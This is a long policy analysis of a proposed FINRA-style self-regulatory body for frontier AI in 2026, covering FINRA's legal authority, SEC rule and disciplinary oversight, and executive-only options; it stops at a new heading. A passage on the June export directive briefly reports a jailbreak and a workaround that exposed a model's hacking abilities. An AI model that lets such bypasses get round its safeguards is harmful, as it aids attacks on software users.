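# Designing a FINRA-like regulator for frontier AI models: legal authority, governance and model vetting

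## What the administration considered in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet the safety of artificial intelligence models. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. According to the article, which the trade publication Claims Journal reprinted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet looked at it.

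All of this came from people who spoke anonymously because the plan was not public. On the record, a White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals. The anonymous sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven hacking and AI companies frustrated by what they saw as inconsistent treatment from Washington. It would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards.

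Bloomberg could not establish most of what a designer has to decide, including what kind of assessment a model would undergo, how the body would be funded, and what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies. The SEC's role is puzzling because OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private companies in July (each was weighing a stock market listing), and the SEC has far less to do with private companies than with listed ones. Bloomberg called the proposed body a "regulatory agency", which leaves unclear whether it would be a government office or, like FINRA, a private body with public powers. The two raise different legal problems. Bloomberg also did not report whether a developer could refuse the review, though it described the plan as closer to the administration's earlier, voluntary approach than to the compulsory steps of June.

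### SROs, frontier models and CAISI

A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under the supervision of a government agency. In the form relevant here, companies must join and the agency can veto the rules, which makes it very different from voluntary self-regulation. FINRA is the SRO for brokerage firms. Mark Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

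Fortune (2026) overstated the case for putting an AI body under the SEC by describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing, as Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. The grid body answers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The SEC has the most experience supervising SROs, but a designer is free to consider other supervisors.

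A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The threshold therefore rises as developers build better models, and proposals differ on how to define it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now clearly lead other American developers, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

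The federal government already tests frontier AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it, dropping the word "safety". CAISI examines models under agreements with their developers. By early May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had not seen, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the small office, less than a hundredth of FINRA's budget. Goldman found it unclear whether CAISI had the money or the authority to do its job.

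### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

The events behind the July plan began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software security flaws unusually quickly. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent met Wall Street executives about Mythos that same month. The sourcing is thin, but the report fits the "outsized" role in AI policy that *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes to him after Mythos. That role may also help explain why the plan that reached Wiles was modeled on financial regulation.

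For some weeks officials seemed unsure what they wanted. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models should go through a process and be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Five days later he told CNBC that nobody at the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (The Star, *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, 2026). An industry-funded body outside the government is one of the few designs that could fit both statements, although Hassett did not mention one.

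On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on voluntary review of frontier models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a mandatory export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. (Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards to keep ordinary users away from its hacking abilities.) Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

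Anthropic objected to the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company gathered from officials that someone had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which it considered trivial. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that resist every narrow jailbreak, so if one such jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, hardly any frontier model could stay on the market.

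Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted that power to rest on a statute and a fair process with a technical basis. It also pointed out that the US government had spent weeks before the launch helping to test Fable 5's safeguards, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. The government still acted against the model after it went on sale, because nobody had settled beforehand what a satisfactory test result would entitle the developer to do.

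Officials instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. The administration feared more broadly that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models, and on 30 June the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The officials and Anthropic cannot both be right about what the workaround exposed, and the directive contained nothing that would let an outsider decide between them.

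The lack of published reasons for the June directive also made it easier to suspect the government's motives. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on one company or the result of excessive zeal about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company which keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

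Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. A regulator would normally impose duties like these on every developer by rule, but Anthropic accepted them in a private negotiation while its main products were offline.

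On 26 June, while the Anthropic controls were still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is Sol, only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this limited launch. During the preview, the government approved access customer by customer, and The Next Web (2026) described the launch as the first by an American AI company under a government-managed access list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly introduced the arrangement as "bad news" and said the process was not quite what the company thought "optimal". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

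Both companies told the government that its demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of this administration, calls the outcome a de facto licensing system. That label seems fair for GPT-5.6, because the developer held back a finished product until officials gave permission, and there was no published standard for what it had to show.

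### The proposals already in circulation

By then several people had suggested a more regular arrangement. On 29 April, Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI. Congress would create an agency to supervise the SRO and require frontier developers to join it. The SRO would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already includes most of the large developers.

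On 25 June Google proposed the same structure in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article and calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). The FARO would start with yearly audits of whether each company follows its own published safety process, and would move on to common technical standards once these exist.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a personal version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Under his plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, if the tests proved sound, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

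Bloomberg's report came three days after that essay and noted that the administration's plan broadly matched it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration and the heads of rival laboratories before going public, and he called the June crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". He therefore seems likely to have had some influence on Bessent's plan, but Bloomberg did not trace the plan to him, Google or Thomas. It would be a mistake to fill gaps in the government's proposal with details from theirs.

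Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark seldom agree in public, but all four praised the essay, and Clark called the framework "excellent". Their support is good evidence that the large developers would cooperate with such a body, but weak evidence that it would work, since they run the companies it would regulate. Critics in Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process and a start-up does not.

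The companies also agreed less than the compliments suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. Altman had been arguing for a US-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

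David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI and crypto czar who still advised Trump on technology, disliked the direction of the debate. On 17 July, the day of the Bloomberg report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its release contributed to a fall in AI-related shares. Sacks called the model "concerning" and saw it as the result of America "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of AI models. He had already influenced AI policy in May, when his phone call to the president helped stop an earlier version of the June executive order about three hours before the signing ceremony, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

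Other officials responded to Kimi K3 by speeding up their work on clearer rules for the industry. That makes some sense, because a company can plan around a fixed review period, unlike a letter that arrives late on a Friday afternoon. But requiring a model to pass a review before release would still be the kind of approval Sacks objected to, whether a government office or a private body did the review. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the FINRA-style body as only "reportedly" under consideration. By early December 2026, the White House had announced no decision on it and was relying on voluntary commitments, under which six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026) reported.

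## Where FINRA's power comes from and how the SEC controls it

FINRA's power over brokerage firms comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal law on securities trading. Section 15(b)(8), in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, makes it unlawful for a registered broker or dealer to trade most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association. (Firms that trade only on a stock exchange of which they are members are exempt.) FINRA is the registered association for brokerage firms, so a firm it expels has to stop trading. Without the membership requirement, FINRA would be a trade association that firms could leave to avoid a fine. AI companies face no similar requirement, and one that breaks a voluntary commitment to the White House can go on selling its models.

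The SEC, not FINRA, registers brokers and dealers, but a firm's registration normally takes effect only once it has joined FINRA. The SEC can also exempt a firm, or a whole class of firms, from joining. So the government decides who has to obey FINRA. An AI body would need the same arrangement because, as Thomas warns, its existing members would have an interest in setting the membership requirement to suit themselves.

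### From a voluntary association to FINRA

In 1938, Congress passed the Maloney Act, which added section 15A to the Exchange Act and let an association of brokers and dealers register with the SEC and police its own members. The industry set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year, according to FINRA's *The “What to Expect” Webcast Series*. Membership was voluntary, but Congress gave firms a commercial reason to join. A provision that is now section 15A(e) lets the association forbid its members to give outside firms better prices or commissions than they give the public. A firm that stayed out could lose the trade discounts that its competitors gave one another.

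In 1975 Congress rewrote section 19, which until then had covered only the SEC's powers over exchanges and securities. The new version covered the registration, duties and oversight of SROs in general, with the aim of "consolidating and expanding" the SEC's oversight, according to the amendment notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. Congress did not make membership generally compulsory until 1983. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms to form FINRA.

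The Washington Examiner suggests that an AI body could begin as voluntary and become compulsory later, as the NASD did in 1983. The history only partly supports this. Firms could lose money by staying out of the NASD, and a voluntary AI body would need a similar incentive. Congress had also strengthened the SEC's control over the NASD in 1975, eight years before it required firms to join.

FINRA is a large organisation with mostly small members. In 2025 it had 3,184 member firms, of which 2,832 were small, and 639,723 registered representatives, the people licensed to deal with customers. It had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, down from 4,200 a year earlier after a round of voluntary buyouts, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its board approved operating expenses of $1.22 billion for 2026, against expected revenues of $1.62 billion, according to its *2026 Annual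 Budget Summary* (2026).

FINRA imposed $77.6 million in fines in 2025, which it keeps out of its operating budget. A $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the total, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA also ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers, barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. Its power to expel firms backs up all its other demands, but it rarely uses that power. It expelled only one firm in 2025 and suspended four.

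### The conditions in section 15A

Before an association can register, the SEC must find that it meets the conditions in section 15A of the Exchange Act. The association must be able to enforce the Act, the SEC's rules and its own rules against its members. It must admit any registered broker or dealer unless the firm has a disqualifying record or falls short of the association's financial, operational or competence standards. It may require members to do a certain type of business, but it may not reject a firm for doing only a small amount of it. A similar rule would help a start-up that wanted to join an AI body alongside Google.

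Members must have fair representation in choosing the directors and running the association, and at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The association must keep fees reasonable and divide them equitably. Its rules must be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation and to protect investors and the public. They may not be designed to fix commissions or minimum profits, or to regulate matters unrelated to the purposes of the Exchange Act, and they may not burden competition more than those purposes require. Many of these conditions guard against a cartel because Congress was letting competitors write rules for their own market.

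The association must also be able to discipline its members, with penalties ranging from censure and fines to expulsion, and its procedures must be fair. It must bring specific charges, notify the accused, let them defend themselves and keep a record. If it imposes a penalty, it must state in writing what the member did, which provision that violated and why the penalty is justified. The government's June letter to Anthropic, as the company described it, would not have met this standard.

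FINRA can sometimes suspend a firm before giving it a hearing. Section 15A(h)(3) allows this when another SRO has already suspended or expelled the firm, or when the firm is in such financial or operating difficulty that it cannot safely stay in business. FINRA must then offer a prompt hearing, and the SEC can put the suspension on hold. Neither ground would cover a model found to be dangerous after its release, so an AI statute would need its own emergency power.

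AI developers could not register an association under the current section 15A, which covers associations of brokers and dealers and bars them from admitting anyone who is not registered as a broker or dealer. Even under a new statute with the same procedure, registration could take nine months or longer. The SEC has 90 days after publishing an application to grant it or open proceedings. The proceedings can last until day 180, and the SEC can extend them by up to 90 days, or longer if the applicant agrees.

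### How the SEC controls the rules

FINRA drafts its own rules, but it has to file every new rule, change and deletion with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes public comments and decides whether to approve it. Section 19(b), given in full in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, sets out this procedure. Under the SEC's filing rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), a rule change can include a new guideline on members' obligations or on how an existing rule will be enforced. If an AI regulator worked under the same definition, raising the pass mark on a hacking test would probably count as a rule change.

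The SEC must approve a rule proposed by FINRA if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act and the SEC's own rules, and must disapprove it otherwise. It is not supposed to reject a lawful rule because it prefers another. In practice, the Act's aims are broad enough to give the SEC considerable discretion, and SEC staff can ask FINRA to change a proposal after filing it.

Section 19(c) also lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules without waiting for a proposal. The SEC has to publish the text and its reasons, and let interested people argue their case in person as well as in writing. The amendment counts as a FINRA rule, not an SEC rule, so FINRA has to enforce it. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power. The possibility still gives FINRA a reason to act first. By contrast, the electricity regulator can order the grid body to propose a standard on a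 specific matter, but according to Thomas it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. He would let the supervisor of an AI body both order a proposal by a deadline and rewrite the rules itself.

### A rule from filing to approval

FINRA's recent change to its rule on day trading shows how long the ordinary route takes. Under the old rule, a customer who bought and sold the same security on the same day at least four times in five business days generally counted as a "pattern day trader". These customers had to keep at least $25,000 in a margin account, which lets them trade partly on credit from the broker. FINRA wanted to drop the label and the minimum, and instead require customers to hold enough of their own money to match their exposure at any point in the day. It argued that an important reason for the old rule had largely disappeared, because commissions no longer wipe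 out the returns of people who trade too much.

FINRA did much of the work before the filing. According to FINRA, its staff normally draft a proposal, have its economists assess the costs and take it to committees of member firms. The board then decides whether to file it with the SEC or first ask for public comment, which usually takes another one or two months. The board approved these amendments at its meeting on 17 and 18 September 2025 (FINRA, 2025), and FINRA filed them on 29 December.

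The statutory review period began when the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The table lists the time limits in section 19(b) beside the dates in this case, most of which come from the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026).

| Step | Limit, counted from publication | Day-trading rule |
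|---|---|---|
| SEC publishes the proposal | Day 0 | 14 January 2026 |
| Public comment closes | Usually 21 days | 4 February |
| SEC approves, disapproves or opens formal proceedings | 45 days | 28 February, but the SEC extended the period |
| The same decision after an extension | 90 days | Approved on 14 April |
| SEC decides after formal proceedings | 180 days | Not needed (13 July) |
| The same decision after an extension | 240 days | Not needed (11 September) |

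FINRA answered the comments on 18 March and on 2 April changed the timetable for introducing the rule. The SEC approved the amended version on the 90th day, the last on which it could do so without opening formal proceedings. The Exchange Act normally bars approval in the first 30 days after publication, but the SEC may approve sooner if it finds good cause and publishes its reason. It used this accelerated approval here and asked for comments on the amendment in the same notice that approved it. That seems harmless when only the timetable changes, but it would be worrying if an amendment changed what the rule requires.

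If the SEC had missed its deadline, the rule would have counted as approved. Congress made this deadline hard to avoid. Once FINRA posts notice of its filing online, the SEC has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register, or the deadline is counted from the online posting. Default approval protects an industry from a regulator that never decides. For an AI body, it would also mean that a safety standard written by the industry could become binding because an understaffed agency ran out of time.

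The new rule took effect on 4 June, with a phase-in period to 20 October 2027, according to Orrick's *FINRA replaces day trading margin requirements with new intraday margin standards* (2026). That was more than eight months after the board's vote. The period from the announcement of Mythos to the broad launch of GPT-5.6 was less than half as long. The ordinary FINRA route is not very fast, and an AI body that had to use it for every new test would fall behind the models. This is a problem for supporters of an SRO for AI, who often argue that it could write rules faster than a government agency.

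### Rules that take effect at once

Under section 19(b)(3), some FINRA rules take effect on the day the SEC receives them. They include interpretations of existing rules, changes to fees, matters of internal administration and any other category the SEC has added by rule. The SEC has 60 days from the filing to suspend such a rule. If it does, it must open the formal proceedings described above and then approve or disapprove the rule.

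FINRA used this route on 2 June 2025 to change when an expulsion takes effect. A federal appeals court had issued a limited injunction to stop FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC could review the decision. FINRA responded by putting most contested expulsions of firms on hold until the SEC finishes its review. It classed the change as "non-controversial", one of the categories the SEC has added, so the rule applied at once. The SEC (2025) published its notice and asked for comments on 17 June, 15 days after the rule took effect.

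The SEC has widened this route. In 2008 the SEC's *Commission Guidance and Amendment to the Rules Relating to Organization* set out changes that the SEC expected would let more rules qualify. At that time the SEC could summarily strike down such a rule within the 60 days, as its *Rules of Practice* (2011) explain. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, limited the SEC to suspending the rule and then going through proceedings.

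In an emergency, a rule can also take effect before the usual filing and comment if the SEC considers this necessary to protect investors, keep markets orderly or safeguard securities and funds. An AI body could use a similar procedure when a tester finds a new method that bypasses the safeguards of several models.

An AI body will probably have to rely on provisions like these to act quickly. Government control is also weakest under them, because members must obey a rule before the supervising agency has made any decision about it. A sensible division might require full approval for the rule that models must pass a hacking test and for the level of danger that counts as a failure, but let the body replace individual test questions immediately.

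### A disciplinary case from examination to court

A FINRA case may begin with a routine examination, a customer's complaint or a suspicious pattern in trading data. FINRA reports that in 2025 it carried out 970 examinations of firms selected by risk and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations with a specific cause. Either the SEC or the SRO must normally inspect a new firm within six months of its registration, though the SEC can delay this by up to six more months for a class of firms.

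To bring formal charges, FINRA's enforcement department files a complaint with the Office of Hearing Officers, a separate office inside FINRA. After the accused firm or person answers, a panel of three hears the case, according to FINRA's *Office of Hearing Officers*. A hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs the panel, and the other two members work or have worked in the industry. Hearing officers take no part in investigations and may not talk to one side without the other. Only FINRA's chief executive can dismiss a hearing officer, who can appeal to a committee of the board.

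In a contested 2016 case over sales of unregistered securities, a panel fined a brokerage firm $1.5 million and barred a man named Hurry from the industry for life, according to The Wealth Advisor. The panel also suspended the firm's president and its chief compliance officer for two years and fined each $50,000.

Either side can appeal a panel's decision to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's appeal body, within 25 days, according to CertFuel, an exam-preparation site for the industry. The council considers the case afresh and can uphold, change or reverse the decision. A rule change that FINRA (2016) proposed enlarged the council to 15 members, with more from outside the industry than inside. The council's decision is final within FINRA unless FINRA's board calls up the case after the council has drafted its decision. In Hurry's case, the council upheld the findings and penalties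 in 2018.

The accused then has 30 days to apply to the SEC for review. The SEC will not take a disciplinary case if the accused skipped FINRA's own appeal. It can also open a review on its own initiative, and FINRA must notify it of every final penalty. To uphold a penalty, the SEC must find that the person did what FINRA found, that the conduct broke the rules, and that FINRA applied those rules in line with the purposes of the Exchange Act. If it cannot, it must set the penalty aside. It can also cancel or reduce a penalty that is excessive or that burdens competition unnecessarily.

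Hurry's case suggests that the SEC's review is more than a formality. All five commissioners agreed that the council had misapplied legal standards and had failed to "clearly explain the bases for its conclusions". The SEC could find these faults because it knows securities law at least as well as FINRA does. An agency that reviewed an AI body's decision to fail a model would need people who could judge the tests as well as the procedure. Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the expertise to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

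After the SEC rules, the accused can go to a federal court of appeals. Pacific Legal Foundation (2024), in a brief for a litigant named Black who was suing FINRA, describes a case that went through every stage. After inspections and an investigation, the case went to a hearing panel and then to the appeal council, which issued an interim order. The hearing office then issued another interim order before the council gave a final decision, which Black could take to the SEC and then to the court. Black had to go through six decisions before reaching a judge outside the system, counting the decision to prosecute, both interim orders and the SEC's ruling.

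Under section 19(d), applying to the SEC for review does not suspend a penalty unless the SEC orders it. However, FINRA's own rules delay fines and suspensions until the SEC decides, and since the 2025 change they also delay most contested expulsions of firms. A bar on an individual still takes effect once FINRA's decision is final. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide whether a model stays on the market while its developer appeals. The choice matters because several years of appeals would outlast the commercial life of most models.

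FINRA has a faster procedure for firms that do not cooperate, for example by withholding information, leaving fees unpaid or ignoring an order to stop some practice. In many of these cases, the firm loses its membership within seven to 21 days after FINRA sends a notice, unless it complies or requests a hearing. Requesting a hearing puts the cancellation on hold. The firm has no right to appeal the outcome to the council, but it can appeal directly to the SEC. This procedure seems better suited to a developer that refuses to hand over a model for testing, since there is little to argue about except whether it refused.

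### What the SEC can do to FINRA itself

Appeals can correct a regulator that is too harsh but not one that is too lenient, because a firm that escapes punishment has no reason to appeal. When the SEC reviews a FINRA penalty, it can lower the penalty but not raise it. A regulator captured by industry would be more likely to do too little than too much, so controls against leniency deserve at least as much attention as appeals in the design of an AI regulator.

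Section 19(g) requires FINRA to obey the Exchange Act, the SEC's rules and its own rules, and to enforce them against its members unless it has a "reasonable justification or excuse". If it fails to do so, the SEC can, after a hearing, censure it, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. Revoking the registration would disrupt the supervision of more than 3,000 firms, so the threat is not very credible. Section 19(h)(4) gives the SEC a more usable power to censure or remove an individual officer or director who has wilfully broken the rules, failed without good reason to enforce them, or wilfully abused their authority.

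The SEC can also discipline brokerage firms itself. It can censure, suspend or deregister a firm under section 15(b)(4), and it can expel a firm from FINRA under section 19(h) for wilful violations of securities law. This gives FINRA a reason to pursue serious cases, because the SEC may bring any that FINRA ignores and embarrass it. The SEC also examines FINRA's regulatory work, budget, governance and pay, according to FINRA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks how well the SEC does this.

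### Checking an AI design against FINRA

Someone reading a proposal for a "FINRA for AI" can put these questions to it:

- Does a statute forbid frontier developers to operate outside the body? If not, the worst the body can do to a developer is lose it as a member.
- Does the government decide who must join, and can a new company insist on being let in?
- Which standards need the supervising agency's approval before they bind anyone, and which take effect at once? The proposal should also state the test for approval and what happens if the agency misses its deadline.
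- Can the agency write a rule itself when the body will not?
- Does a developer get specific charges, a hearing and an appeal to the agency and then a court, and can its model stay on sale in the meantime?
- Can the agency punish the body and its officers for failing to enforce, and can it act directly against a developer?
- Does the agency have enough technical staff to disagree with the body?

A design could pass on every point and still work less well than FINRA, because some of FINRA's strengths come from its industry rather than the statute. FINRA enforces a large body of securities law that Congress, the SEC and the courts have built up since the 1930s, while an AI body would have to decide for itself much of what counts as unacceptable danger. FINRA can also draw on thousands of firms to find two industry panellists with no stake in a case. There are only a handful of frontier developers,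 so almost anyone qualified to sit on a panel would be a competitor or former colleague of the accused.

The small number of developers would also weaken expulsion, the main penalty. When FINRA expels a brokerage firm, customers can take their business to one of the 3,000 others. Expelling OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would also hurt every business that had built its products on that company's models. The government would be under great pressure to prevent this, and the developers would know that. An AI body would therefore need penalties it would be willing to use, such as holding back a single model or restricting who can use it.

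## What can be set up without an act of Congress

Without Congress, a president can encourage a private AI regulator, send it work and favour the companies that join it, but cannot make joining compulsory the way the Exchange Act does for brokerage firms. An executive order instructs people who work for the president. It binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president power over that company.

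The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952. President Truman had ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Court held that no statute allowed the seizure and that Truman could not make law himself. An order telling AI companies to join an SRO would probably fail for the same reason, however real the danger from AI-driven hacking. Congress has never required AI developers to join one, so officials could not lawfully punish a developer that refused.

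The president's other tools differ in what a company risks by refusing. The table runs from the weakest hold to the strongest.

| Tool | Legal source | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| An order telling agencies to offer testing | The president's control of the executive branch | None set by law |
| A voluntary agreement among companies | Defense Production Act, section 708 | No antitrust defence |
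| Conditions on federal purchasing | Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 | Loss of federal sales |
| A demand for information | Defense Production Act, section 705 | A fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Heavy fines, or up to 20 years in prison, for unlicensed exports |

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

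Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets competitors cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or to the country's preparations for it. The government then brings the companies together to draft an agreement. Before it can take effect, the Attorney General must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

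A company has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law if it proves that it followed the required procedure and the agreement's terms. The defence fails if the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

An AI body set up without a statute would need this protection from antitrust law, as a 1941 Supreme Court case shows. The Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers, had set up its own rules against copying, with tribunals and fines to enforce them, and its members boycotted shops that sold copies. The Court held the scheme illegal and called the guild an "extra-governmental agency". If the leading AI developers agreed among themselves to cut off any company that skipped a safety test, that company could bring a similar case. Judges might treat a real safety standard more leniently than the guild's boycott, but a losing defendant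 pays triple damages, so few company lawyers would want to take the risk.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is exempt and remains in force. Trump made a finding that used the section's wording in a memorandum of 11 June 2026 to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The finding concerned munitions and supply chains, so an agreement on AI models would probably need a new one.

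The administration has used other parts of the act freely. In October 2026 it planned to spend money under the act to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. It also put funds into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn the act into a general tool of economic intervention. The pipeline supports that argument, but an agreement on hacking tests would fit the act better, because the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

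The harder problem is that past agreements under section 708 have mostly helped the government obtain things, such as merchant ships for the military and medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using one to keep products off the market would be new. The agreement would also be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail a test could decline to sign. It would lose only a legal defence that it would not need outside the agreement.

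Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to provide information. President Biden relied on the act in October 2023 when he ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could issue another one as long as Congress keeps renewing section 705, which is not permanent. Officials could then demand the results of a hacking test, but they could not use section 705 to make the developer fix the model or delay its release.

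### Purchasing conditions and export controls

The 1949 procurement act lets the president set policies for economical and efficient federal purchasing. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's "unbiased AI" principles. A similar order could direct agencies to prefer models that a recognised private body had tested. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns developers that voluntary standards may later become requirements in government contracts.

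Courts have limited how far such conditions can extend to the rest of a company's business. When Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, several federal appeals courts kept the requirement blocked, largely because they saw it as a public health measure rather than a purchasing policy. An agency can surely insist on a safety test for the model it is buying. A rule that contractors may not sell an untested model to anyone would look much more like the vaccine requirement. A developer can also always give up federal business. Anthropic kept its limits on military use even when the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk.

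Export controls bind a company whether or not it sells to the government. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it, without first making a public rule. The 2018 export control act exempts these decisions from most of the procedures and court review that apply to ordinary regulation. This is why Commerce could act so quickly against Anthropic in June, and why Anthropic had few ways to challenge the decision.

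Even so, export controls are a poor substitute for a regulator. They do not stop a developer from serving American citizens in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time in June, but a developer that could do so could have kept its American customers. The regulations also generally exclude already published technology, so they would restrict an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) much less once its developer had released it.

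A president could come closest to compulsory membership by having Commerce attach conditions to export licences. A licence to serve foreign customers might require the developer to pass a private body's tests, and few frontier developers could afford to lose those customers. But Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control what foreigners receive, and a developer could argue that Commerce was using it to regulate the domestic industry. The private body could also lose its power as soon as a new administration changed the licence terms.

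### Who may create the body

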